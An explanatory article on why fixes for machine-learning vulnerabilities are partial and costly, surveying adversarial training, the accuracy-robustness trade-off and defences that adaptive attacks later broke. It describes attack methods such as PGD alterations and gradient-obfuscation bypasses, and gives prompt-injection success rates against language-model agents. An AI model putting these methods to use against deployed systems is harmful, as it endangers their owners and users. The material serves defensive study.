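# Why fixes for machine-learning vulnerabilities are often partial and costly

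## What a patch does in ordinary software and in a trained model

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer system do what its owners meant to prevent, such as exposing private files or running a malicious program. In ordinary software, programmers usually fix a vulnerability with a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Developers have found vulnerabilities much harder to remove from machine-learning models, the trained systems that sort images, detect malware and answer questions in chatbots. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so a flaw in it seldom has a specific location that a programmer could correct. Developers instead retrain the model, filter its inputs or restrict what the surrounding system can do. These measures tend to stop some attacks but not others, and they reduce accuracy, use more computing power, slow the system down or make it refuse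 harmless requests.

### The ordinary case

A program might set aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name and then copy in whatever the user types. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can take control of the program. This is called a buffer overflow. The fix is a line or two of code that rejects any name longer than 64 bytes. Sending 65 bytes tests the fix, but reading the code gives better assurance, because the condition covers every overlong name, including those nobody has tried. The fix doesn't affect names that fit.

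*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) traces common software flaws to isolated mistakes, such as unchecked input or wrongly set access rights, which programmers often correct with small code changes. NIST, the US standards agency, describes patches in its glossary entry *patch management* (2016) as usually the most effective answer to a software flaw and often the only fully effective one.

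The alternative to a patch is a mitigation. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a fix as a change that removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, and a mitigation as one that reduces the impact but leaves the code in place, for example by filtering traffic. A trained model has no vulnerable code to remove, so the distinction has to depend on what the change is meant to do. Retraining a model so that an attack stops working is a patch because it is meant to remove the vulnerability, even if it only partly succeeds. A filter that screens requests is a mitigation because it leaves the model as vulnerable as it was.

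### Why a trained model has no line to correct

A model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. To train an image classifier, a developer collects images with correct labels and starts from random weights. The training program runs a batch of images through the calculation and computes how far the answers are from the labels. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the directions that would. After many repetitions, the answers are mostly right, and the result is a file of numbers. Developers train the language models behind chatbots in much the same way, using text instead of labelled images.

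Suppose someone finds an altered photograph of a stop sign that the classifier labels as a speed-limit sign. This is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The model's file contains no rule about stop signs for a programmer to fix. The same weights produce the answers for all images, so a change that corrects the answer for this photograph may make the answers for some others wrong.

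A developer correcting a trained model also has no written rule to check the correction against. In the ordinary program, the limit of 64 bytes existed before anyone wrote the faulty code, and the patch enforces it. Nobody can write down an equivalent rule for "looks like a stop sign", which is why developers train a model instead, so the labelled examples are the only statement of what the developer wants. These examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, has more than 360,000 digits. The developer can add the altered stop sign to the training data and confirm that the new model classifies it correctly, but passing that test is weak evidence that the model will handle the next alteration. The failure itself also gives the developer little guidance because, as Sinha and colleagues point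 out, it is often difficult to tell why a model failed in a particular case.

All this applies to the weights, but the software around them is ordinary, and its bugs can be patched in the usual way. Spring and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building models. It was listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2018-10055, and existing procedures handled it without trouble. Spring and colleagues class such a bug as an implementation flaw, whereas the weakness to altered images belongs to the algorithm, and every model trained with that algorithm can inherit it. Older computing has few precedents for a flaw in the algorithm itself. The most recent they could name was in MD5, a method for computing a file's fingerprint, against which researchers showed practical attacks in 2008. Users of MD5 could move to a stronger method,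 but nobody knew in principle how to prevent the attacks on trained classifiers.

However, a flawed model does not necessarily make the whole product unsafe. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by putting proper controls around them. An email assistant without permission to send mail cannot forward anyone's inbox, whatever its model outputs.

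### The claim of Lohn and Hoffman

Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, turned this contrast into a general claim about security practice. They list four ways in which machine-learning vulnerabilities tend to differ from ordinary ones:

1. Patches are harder to make. They "often only partially close the security hole while incurring significant expense or performance penalties", which is why the brief wants disclosures to put mitigations first.
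2. Many systems are inherently vulnerable, in the sense that the vendor knows of a flaw and cannot or will not remove it. Lohn and Hoffman compare them to software that has lost its vendor's support, like the old Windows XP machines that left Britain's National Health Service exposed in the WannaCry attack of 2017.
3. A flaw can be specific to one user. A phone that adapts its face recognition to its owner ends up with a slightly different model from the next phone, so a deceptive image may unlock one and fail on the other. A security team cannot find the vulnerable phones by looking up a version number.
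4. Published attack code is less useful to real attackers. A pattern painted on a missile launcher may hide it from a detector in most video frames, but a single frame from a bad angle gives it away.

The brief allows for exceptions to all four, and language models have since created large exceptions to the last two. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document released with a model), Anthropic warns that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any AI agent that processes the page, without the attacker having to target particular users. Such an attack also does not depend on lighting or camera angles.

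Lohn and Hoffman also give four reasons why a vendor may leave a known flaw unfixed. A complete fix may not exist; the winning defence in one image-classification contest failed more than half the time. Retraining may cost too much, which is why OpenAI left a known bug in its language model GPT-3. The more secure model may perform too badly to be worth having. The fourth reason, which has no close counterpart in the buffer-overflow example, is that securing a model against one type of attack can make another type easier. For example, a defence against alterations that hide a tank might help an attacker make the model detect tanks where there are none. Lohn and Hoffman call the evidence for this trade-off early.

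Their evidence for the broader claim is also thin. The brief says that fixes for a range of applications bring modest security gains and large performance losses, but the only reference it cites for this is a 2019 paper on image classifiers. The mechanism is plausible for any trained model. Evidence from individual cases is needed to determine how much of a vulnerability a given fix leaves open and how much it reduces performance.

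### Spectre and Meltdown

Some flaws in ordinary computing have also been hard to fix. Lohn and Hoffman cite Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities that became public in January 2018, as examples. They write that because the flaws were in hardware, fixes took a long time to arrive and made computers slower.

Meltdown and Spectre both arise because modern processors save time by running some instructions before confirming that the program needs them or is allowed to run them. If either condition turns out to be false, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory from which an attacker can recover secrets. In Meltdown, instructions that run early get past the barrier that protects the operating system's memory. In Spectre, the attacker manipulates the processor's predictions so that another program carries out steps it would never normally take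 and leaks its own data.

Meltdown had a fairly direct fix, which was to separate the operating system's memory more strictly from that of other programs. Security Boulevard's *Major CPU Flaws Meltdown, Spectre Put Most Computers at Risk* (2018) reported an estimated slowdown of 5 to 30 percent for tasks that constantly call on the operating system, and no noticeable effect in general use. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) points out that this change did nothing against Spectre. The chip maker AMD did not release updates for one Spectre variant until April, according to ITPro's *Meltdown and Spectre* (2018).

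*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) found that designers could by then deal with Meltdown in new processors at reasonably low cost, but that the commonly deployed mitigations for Spectre, even in combination, covered only a small subset of the known variants. Researchers at ETH Zurich later found another Spectre-type flaw and measured a slowdown of up to 2.7 percent from Intel's update and 1.6 to 8.3 percent from software alternatives (HotHardware, *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*). In August 2026, Davoli, Bognar and colleagues still called such attacks a critical concern and proposed a new processor instruction to counter two of the variants.

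So the comparison holds much better for Spectre than for Meltdown. Both flaws were in hardware, so being in hardware cannot be the whole explanation. Meltdown got past one particular barrier, whereas Spectre abuses prediction, which processors need in order to be fast. A trained model closely resembles the Spectre case, because the weights that an attacker exploits are the ones that make the model useful. Sinha and colleagues draw the same parallel and describe how the industry copes by patching known exploits where it can, making attacks require more resources and layering several defences.

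### Measuring what a fix gains and what it costs

The two basic measures for a classifier are clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs it gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit. Researchers usually estimate robust accuracy by running attacks, so a published figure can fall when someone devises a better attack.

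The stated limit is part of the threat model, which sets out what the attacker can change, what they know and how many attempts they get. Researchers often restrict the attacker to very small changes because these are mathematically convenient. Spring and colleagues object that someone who can alter a file at all can usually alter as much of it as they like.

A drop in clean accuracy matters because most inputs are not attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) calculates when a robust model is worth that drop. The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and that none succeeds against the robust one. The robust model is then worth having only if it gives up less than *A* × *p* in accuracy, where *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy and *p* is the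 share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05 percent accurate. A larger drop is acceptable if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it may in fraud. The acceptable drop is smaller once the computation needed for training is counted, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount for a robust model. They conclude that most companies do better with safeguards outside the model.

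Filters and detectors have a different drawback, the false positive, which is a harmless input that the system blocks. Biggio (2024), in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, warns that when attacks are rare, even an extremely low false-positive rate can be unacceptable. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a filter that catches all 100 and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest will block 9,999 harmless requests, about 99 percent of everything it blocks. A filter also adds latency, the time a user waits for an answer, if the system must finish the check before continuing.

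### What a 99 percent block rate means

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker gets the intended result, and the two rates can differ greatly. Suppose a defence blocks 99 percent of attempts. If attempts are independent, the probability that 100 of them all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95 percent. If a better defence lets through only 0.5 percent of attempts, the attacker needs 200 attempts, twice as many, to reach the same 63 percent chance.

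Published tests of prompt injection show how far real results differ from the formula. In this attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
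|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| The same | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a later benchmark built with Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, coding tasks, no added safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%) |

The measured values are all lower, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how that can happen. They examined repeated attacks with 159 harmful prompts on several language models. For any single prompt, the chance of success followed the formula. The average over all prompts rose more slowly, because some prompts had a tiny chance of working and kept failing over very many attempts. For example, suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success against half the targets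 and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is then 1 percent, but 100 attempts per target break only 43 percent of the targets, and no number of attempts will break more than half.

Attempts on a single target are seldom independent. An attacker who repeats a failed trick with minor changes may fail again for the same reason. Anthropic also notes that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

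An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat, can succeed more often than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, but a person who studies the refusals can improve. If the chance of success is 1 percent for each of the first 50 attempts and 5 percent for each of the next 50, the attacker has about a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. At a constant 1 percent, that would take about 300 attempts. Testing against a fixed list of old attacks cannot reveal this improvement, and Anthropic warns that such lists give a false sense of security. For its coding test, it used an attacker that had refined its methods on the same scenarios against earlier models. Few real attackers have that advantage, but they can reuse whatever works, so after one success their chance per attempt is no longer 1 percent.

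## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Lohn and Hoffman illustrate their claim about partial and costly patches with the winner of a competition to protect image classifiers. They write that the winning model's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, that it needed additional training on over a billion images, and that the same types of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. The winning team used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. It is the most widely studied defence for image classifiers, and researchers have measured its drawbacks in some detail.

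### The competition example

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tests classifiers that sort photographs from ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. In most of the tests, an attacker may change each colour value in a photograph by up to 16 on a scale of 256.

Xie and colleagues noticed that such changes grow as they pass through the network. A network computes many intermediate maps, each marking where some pattern occurs in the picture. For an attacked image, these maps show strong signals in places with nothing relevant in them. The team therefore added blocks that smooth each map by replacing every value with a weighted average over the whole picture, then add the result back to the original map to preserve real detail. They then trained the whole network on attacked images.

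The brief's figures come from more than one model. In the table, a "step" is one round of adjustment by an attacker with full access to the model.

| Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, no smoothing | 78.91% | 62.32% | 52.5% (10 steps), 39.2% (2,000 steps) |
| ResNet-152, four smoothing blocks | 79.08% | 65.30% | 55.7% (10 steps), 42.6% (2,000 steps) |
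| Competition winner, a ResNeXt-101 with smoothing throughout | not given | not given | 56.0% (10 steps), 40.4% (100 steps) |

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the plain ResNet-152, which Xie and colleagues trained for comparison, from 79 to 62 percent on ordinary photographs. With smoothing blocks, the same network dropped to about 65 percent. The paper doesn't report the winning entry's accuracy on ordinary photographs. That entry scored 50.6 percent in the competition, so it failed slightly less than half the time. It fails more than half the time against an attacker who has full access to it and takes 100 steps. Many of the failures are not caused by attacks. The plain ResNet-152 misclassifies about 38 of every 100 ordinary photographs, and the longest attack raises this to about 61.

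Lohn and Hoffman's figure of a billion images does not appear in the paper by Xie and colleagues, who collected no extra photographs. Xie and colleagues went through ImageNet's training images 110 times, which makes about 141 million altered images. They used 30 steps to find each alteration, or about 4.2 billion runs through the network in total, so Lohn and Hoffman may have counted search steps as images.

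Even with these corrections, the fix in this example was partial and expensive. The tests may overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker had to make the model choose one randomly selected wrong category for each image, which is harder than causing any wrong answer. The entry was still a large advance. The competition counted an image as correct only if the model correctly classified the altered versions from all 48 attackers, who could change each colour value by up to 32. The runner-up scored 40.8 percent, and every other team scored below 10. When Xie and colleagues applied the same rule to the previous year's winner, using only five attackers, it scored 0.04 percent.

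*CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on attacks for the same competition, describes adversarial training on ImageNet as "computationally impractical" and says defenders therefore looked for substitutes, such as cleaning up images before they reached the classifier. Xie and colleagues spread the work over 128 GPUs, the processors on which developers usually train such models. Training the plain ResNet-152 took about 52 hours, or roughly 6,700 GPU-hours.

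### How the training works

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the model's average error on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead look for weights that make the average error small after an attacker has done their worst to every image:

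minimise over *θ* the average of [ the maximum over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for an image and *y* for its correct label. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The alteration *δ* can be any change in the permitted set *S*, for example any change of at most 8 per colour value. Developers call this a min-max objective because the attacker maximises the loss that the developer tries to minimise.

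Nobody can calculate the worst alteration directly for a large network, so the training program searches for it. The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Run the image through the network, then work backwards from the loss to find out, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
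3. Move every value by a small fixed amount in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been *K* rounds.

Suppose a colour value is 100, the limit on the total change is 8 and each step is 2. If the harmful direction is always upwards, the value reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. The program then adjusts the weights using the altered image and its correct label. It begins a new search for the next batch of images, because the old alterations are of little use once the weights have changed.

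Attackers can use the same search, PGD. *Hacking AI*, an earlier report from CSET, the Georgetown centre that published the brief, describes using it to alter a photograph of a university building so that a common classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and about a second on a free online GPU. That classifier had no defence, but the comparison with the defender's 52 hours on 128 GPUs gives an idea of how much more computing a defender can need than an attacker.

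The search may not find the worst alteration. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. From this, they conjectured that a model trained against PGD would resist any attacker who relies on the same kind of slope information, though they acknowledged that isolated, worse alterations might exist. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, classified 46 percent of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

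The search is also why adversarial training takes so much computation. Each of the *K* steps needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. An update therefore takes *K* + 1 forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. A common setting for small images is 7 steps, or 8 passes per update, and in practice such training takes about 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. Xie and colleagues used 30 steps, or 31 passes. At that ratio, ordinary training of their ResNet-152 would have taken a little over 200 GPU-hours.

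Raff and colleagues' estimate of 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation is much higher than 31 times, so the search alone cannot explain it. Larger networks may explain part of the difference. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, because the boundary between two categories has to bend around every permitted version of every image.

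### Cheaper versions and how they fail

Researchers have reduced the computation needed for adversarial training in two main ways. One, called "free" adversarial training, uses a single backward pass to compute how the loss depends on both the weights and the pixels, then updates the weights and the image together. It repeats this several times on each batch so that the alteration to the image can build up, and it goes through the whole training set correspondingly fewer times. The total computation is then about the same as for ordinary training. An ImageNet model trained this way took two days on four GPUs, about 190 GPU-hours, and classified 40 percent of images correctly under PGD attacks. That result is not directly comparable with Xie's figures because the tests differed.

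Too few repeats leave the alterations weak, but too many lower the network's accuracy because it trains on the same few images over and over.

"Fast" adversarial training keeps the separate search but reduces it to a single large step from a random starting point, so an update takes two passes. One-step training is older than PGD training, and Mądry and colleagues mentioned in 2017 that others had found important shortcomings in it. The random start helps, but training can still collapse, even within a single pass through the training set. The model then does very well against the attack it trained on, while a PGD attack with more steps defeats it on nearly every image. This can happen because a single step follows the slope of the loss at one point, and the network can lower its training error by changing the slope there so that the step produces a harmless alteration. The worst alterations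 are still within the limit, but the one-step search no longer finds them.

Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and a developer who watches only the one-step results will miss it. The developer can detect it with little extra computation by running the slower multi-step attack on a few hundred separate images during training, and can then go back to an earlier version of the model. One-step training is therefore usable as long as this testing continues.

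### Why accuracy falls

Adversarial training requires extra computation, and it also often makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task to explain why.

Each example in the task belongs to class +1 or class −1, and the classifier must predict which from a list of numbers called features. The list might contain one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature equals the class in 95 percent of examples and the opposite class in the rest. Each weak feature has a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.3 for class +1 or −0.3 for class −1. Its sign matches the class only about 62 percent of the time.

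Averaging the weak features removes most of the noise. For class +1, the average still has a mean of 0.3, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations below the mean. A classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9 percent of the time, more often than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can move the average of the weak features from around 0.3 to around −0.3, and the classifier that relies on that average is then right about 0.1 percent of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which is still positive, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack.

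No way of combining the features avoids this problem. In 5 of every 100 ordinary examples, the strong feature indicates the wrong class, while the weak features usually indicate the right one. To classify more than 95 percent of ordinary examples correctly, a classifier must follow the weak features in some of these cases. But an attacker can create the same conflict by shifting the weak features of an example whose strong feature is correct. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so whenever following the weak features is right for an ordinary example, it is wrong for the attacked one.

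A classifier that is 99 percent accurate on ordinary examples makes only one mistake per 100, so it must follow the weak features in at least four of the five cases where the strong feature misleads. Under attack, it also follows them in at least four-fifths of the 95 cases where the strong feature is right, and gets at most 19 of those correct. In general, robust accuracy on this task cannot exceed 19 times the clean error rate, so a classifier with 96 percent clean accuracy has a ceiling of 76 percent. More training data would not raise the ceiling, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with complete knowledge of how the examples arise.

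Photographs also contain something like weak features. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a classifier that tells wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Snow is a useful clue because many of the wolf pictures have it, but an attacker can add a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky. A developer can train the model to ignore snow, but the model will then be worse at telling wolves from huskies in unaltered pictures.

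Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the effect in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A simple classifier trained in the ordinary way gave weight even to pixels weakly connected to the label, while the robust version gave no weight to pixels whose connection fell below a certain threshold. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but as the training set grew, the robust models became less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones.

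### The dispute over whether the loss is necessary

Several comparisons on real images match the result from the artificial task. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet models and fits a curve relating their accuracy to the size of the alteration needed to fool them. By that curve, the alteration needed to fool a model with 80 percent accuracy is about a third the size of that needed for a model with 60 percent. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), two networks trained on CIFAR-10 lose clean accuracy and gain robust accuracy as a single training setting increases. But these results cover only models trained so far, and better methods might produce models that improve on both measures.

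Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in real image data. In the artificial task, examples from the two classes overlap, and the attacker can make one class look like the other. If real classes are far enough apart, an attacker limited to small changes cannot do this.

They measured the distance between images as the largest difference in any single colour value, with values running from 0 to 1. For each dataset, they then found the two closest training images with different labels:

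| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For SVHN and ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first removed a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. All the distances between classes are then at least three times the attack limit, though twice would be enough. If two classes are at least 2*r* apart and the attacker can move an image by less than *r*, the altered image is always closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore right on every image, attacked or not. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists for any data separated in this way.

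The proof doesn't show developers how to build a practical classifier, because the one it describes measures the distance to every image that could belong to a class, including those nobody has photographed. Separation is also a weaker condition than it sounds, since two images count as far apart on this measure if even one pixel differs greatly. Still, the result rules out the explanation that accuracy falls because the images in these datasets are too similar for any classifier to resist the usual attacks.

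Yang and colleagues blame training methods instead. The robust models in their experiments did much better on training images than on new ones, with and without attacks. Adding dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, writing that even if perfect classifiers exist for a real dataset, the best current models may still get their accuracy from fragile features and would lose some of it in robust training.

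If poor learning causes part of the loss, more data should help, which it could not do in the artificial task. There is some evidence that it does. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 186 robust models and averaged their clean accuracy by year of publication. On CIFAR-10, the average stayed between about 85 and 88 percent from 2018 to 2022, then reached 93.2 percent in 2023 and 91.4 percent in 2024. Bunzel partly credits a 2023 method that uses images from diffusion models, a type of image generator. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, and a generator can supply millions more images.

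However, the yearly averages do not separate the effect of additional data from that of better networks. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6 percent in 2019 to 77.4 percent in 2024, although 29 of the 30 models used no additional data. The best ordinary models improved less, from 87.5 to 91.0 percent, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to about 14.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how much further the gap can shrink. The artificial task proves that a trade-off can exist, but the distances between real images suggest that it need not exist for these datasets. A developer who needs a robust classifier today still has to accept some loss of accuracy, because no one has yet trained the models that would settle the dispute.

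### Protection against one kind of alteration

Everything so far assumes that the attacker changes every colour value slightly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied other kinds of attack in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, which Lohn and Hoffman cite for the claim that securing a model against one attack can make another easier.

The artificial task shows how this can happen. The strong feature was safe when the attacker could change every feature by 0.6. If the attacker can instead change a single feature by 2, the strong feature can go from 1 to −1, and a classifier that relies on it alone is always wrong. Changing one weak feature by 2 moves the average of the 100 weak features by only 0.02, so a classifier that uses the average is still right about 99.7 percent of the time.

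Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier for this task has an error rate of at least 50 percent, averaged over the two attackers, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. They prove nearly the same result for a pair of attackers where one makes small changes everywhere in the picture and the other slightly rotates or shifts it. In that version, the rotation moves the strong feature to a different position, so the classifier can no longer locate it.

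They do not claim that real images must behave like this, and the conflict was milder in their experiments. They trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several kinds of alteration at once, using whichever was most harmful for each image. These models usually had 5 to 10 percent more error than models trained and tested on one kind of alteration.

One MNIST model did much worse. Tramèr and Boneh trained it against attacks under three types of limit: on the largest change to any pixel, on the sum of all changes, and on the square root of the sum of their squares. It appeared to resist all three types of attack, but its accuracy fell to 52 percent under attacks that do not follow the slope of the loss. Training had made the slope misleading, much as in the collapse of "fast" training, except that here the training attacks had used many steps. Even the better results may be too high, because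 Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting some of their attacks from several random points. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a follow-up, points out this omission. Restarts might have lowered the robust accuracy further.

Tramèr and Boneh note that combining two classifiers, each robust to one kind of alteration, may produce a model that is robust to neither. An attacker can also mix methods, for example by adding a small rotation to slight changes in colour, and the mixture can succeed where each method alone would fail at full strength. A developer would have to train against these mixtures as well, and each additional search for successful alterations adds computation to training. The developer can also train only against attacks that someone has already thought of.

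A robust accuracy figure therefore applies only to the alterations that the threat model covers. A classifier with 60 percent robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 per colour value may have far less against changes of 16, a sticker on the object or a tilted camera. A developer has no general reason to expect adversarial training to protect against alterations outside the limit used in training.

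### The best current figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four. The newest entry in Bunzel's July 2026 count dates from 2024, and one method, MeanSparse, leads all four rankings. Its inventors apply it to a network that has already had robust training. The table compares its results with those of the best ordinary model for the same images.

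| Images and attack limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value up to 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, overall size up to 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), each value up to 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 32% |
| ImageNet, each value up to 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 16% |

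The last column extends the calculation by Raff and colleagues to robust models that sometimes fail under attack, and keeps the other assumptions the same. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when attacks make up more than *g* / (*g* + *R*) of all inputs, where *g* is the loss of clean accuracy and *R* is the robust accuracy. On ImageNet, this threshold is about one image in six, and few systems are attacked that often.

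Part of the loss in the table comes from comparing different kinds of network, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs. Where published figures allowed, Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary versions of the same network, or with a related network when no figure existed for the same one. In these comparisons, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. In two cases across the four rankings, the robust model was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robust models rarely give the accuracy of the ordinary version, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84 percent cannot tell whether robustness lowered it by 2 points or 10.

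The amount of computation used in training is even harder to compare. For each model, RobustBench lists the two accuracies, the type of network and whether the developers used extra data, but not how much computation the training took. MeanSparse adds little training, but it starts from networks that other teams had already fully trained. Public figures for the 2018 ImageNet model show 62.3 percent accuracy on clean images, 39.2 percent under the longest attack, and about 6,700 GPU-hours of training. The current leader has far higher accuracy both on clean images and under attack, but the attacker in its test may change each colour value by only about a quarter as much.

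## Image defences that later failed, and defences that carry a proof

When "fast" adversarial training collapses, the model looks robust only because the one-step search no longer finds the alterations that fool it. Many other defences for image classifiers have looked robust for similar reasons. Their designers reported high accuracy against existing attacks, but other researchers then built better attacks and showed that the errors remained. A smaller group of defences comes with a mathematical proof of robustness, but the proof covers only small changes to the image and requires a lot of computation.

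### Hiding the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers, including PGD, follow the gradient (slope) of the loss. If a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, PGD fails to find altered images that fool the model, so the measured robust accuracy is high. Those images still exist, though, and an attacker can find them in other ways.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

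One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Raising it to 0.72 changes the code, though, and enough such changes still fool the network. The designers built an attack specifically for the encoded images and measured 50 percent accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the code rose smoothly instead of in jumps. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong but good enough to guide the attack over many steps, and accuracy fell to 0 percent.

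Other defences used randomness. One resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border, so the gradient differed from run to run. Its designers wrote that an attack covering many more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked it by following the gradient averaged over random draws, which reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to 0.

Both defences that withstood attack were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' model still classified 47 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

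### Better tests that still fell short

Researchers responded by testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defences came with such a test in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They took thirteen defences from three major conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and circumvented all of them.

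The table gives examples from both studies. The attacker's limit differs between rows, but the two figures in each row use the same one.

| Defence | How it works | Claimed robust accuracy | Under a better attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture before classifying it | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the picture with an image generator | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
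| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns colour values into codes | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different tasks | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
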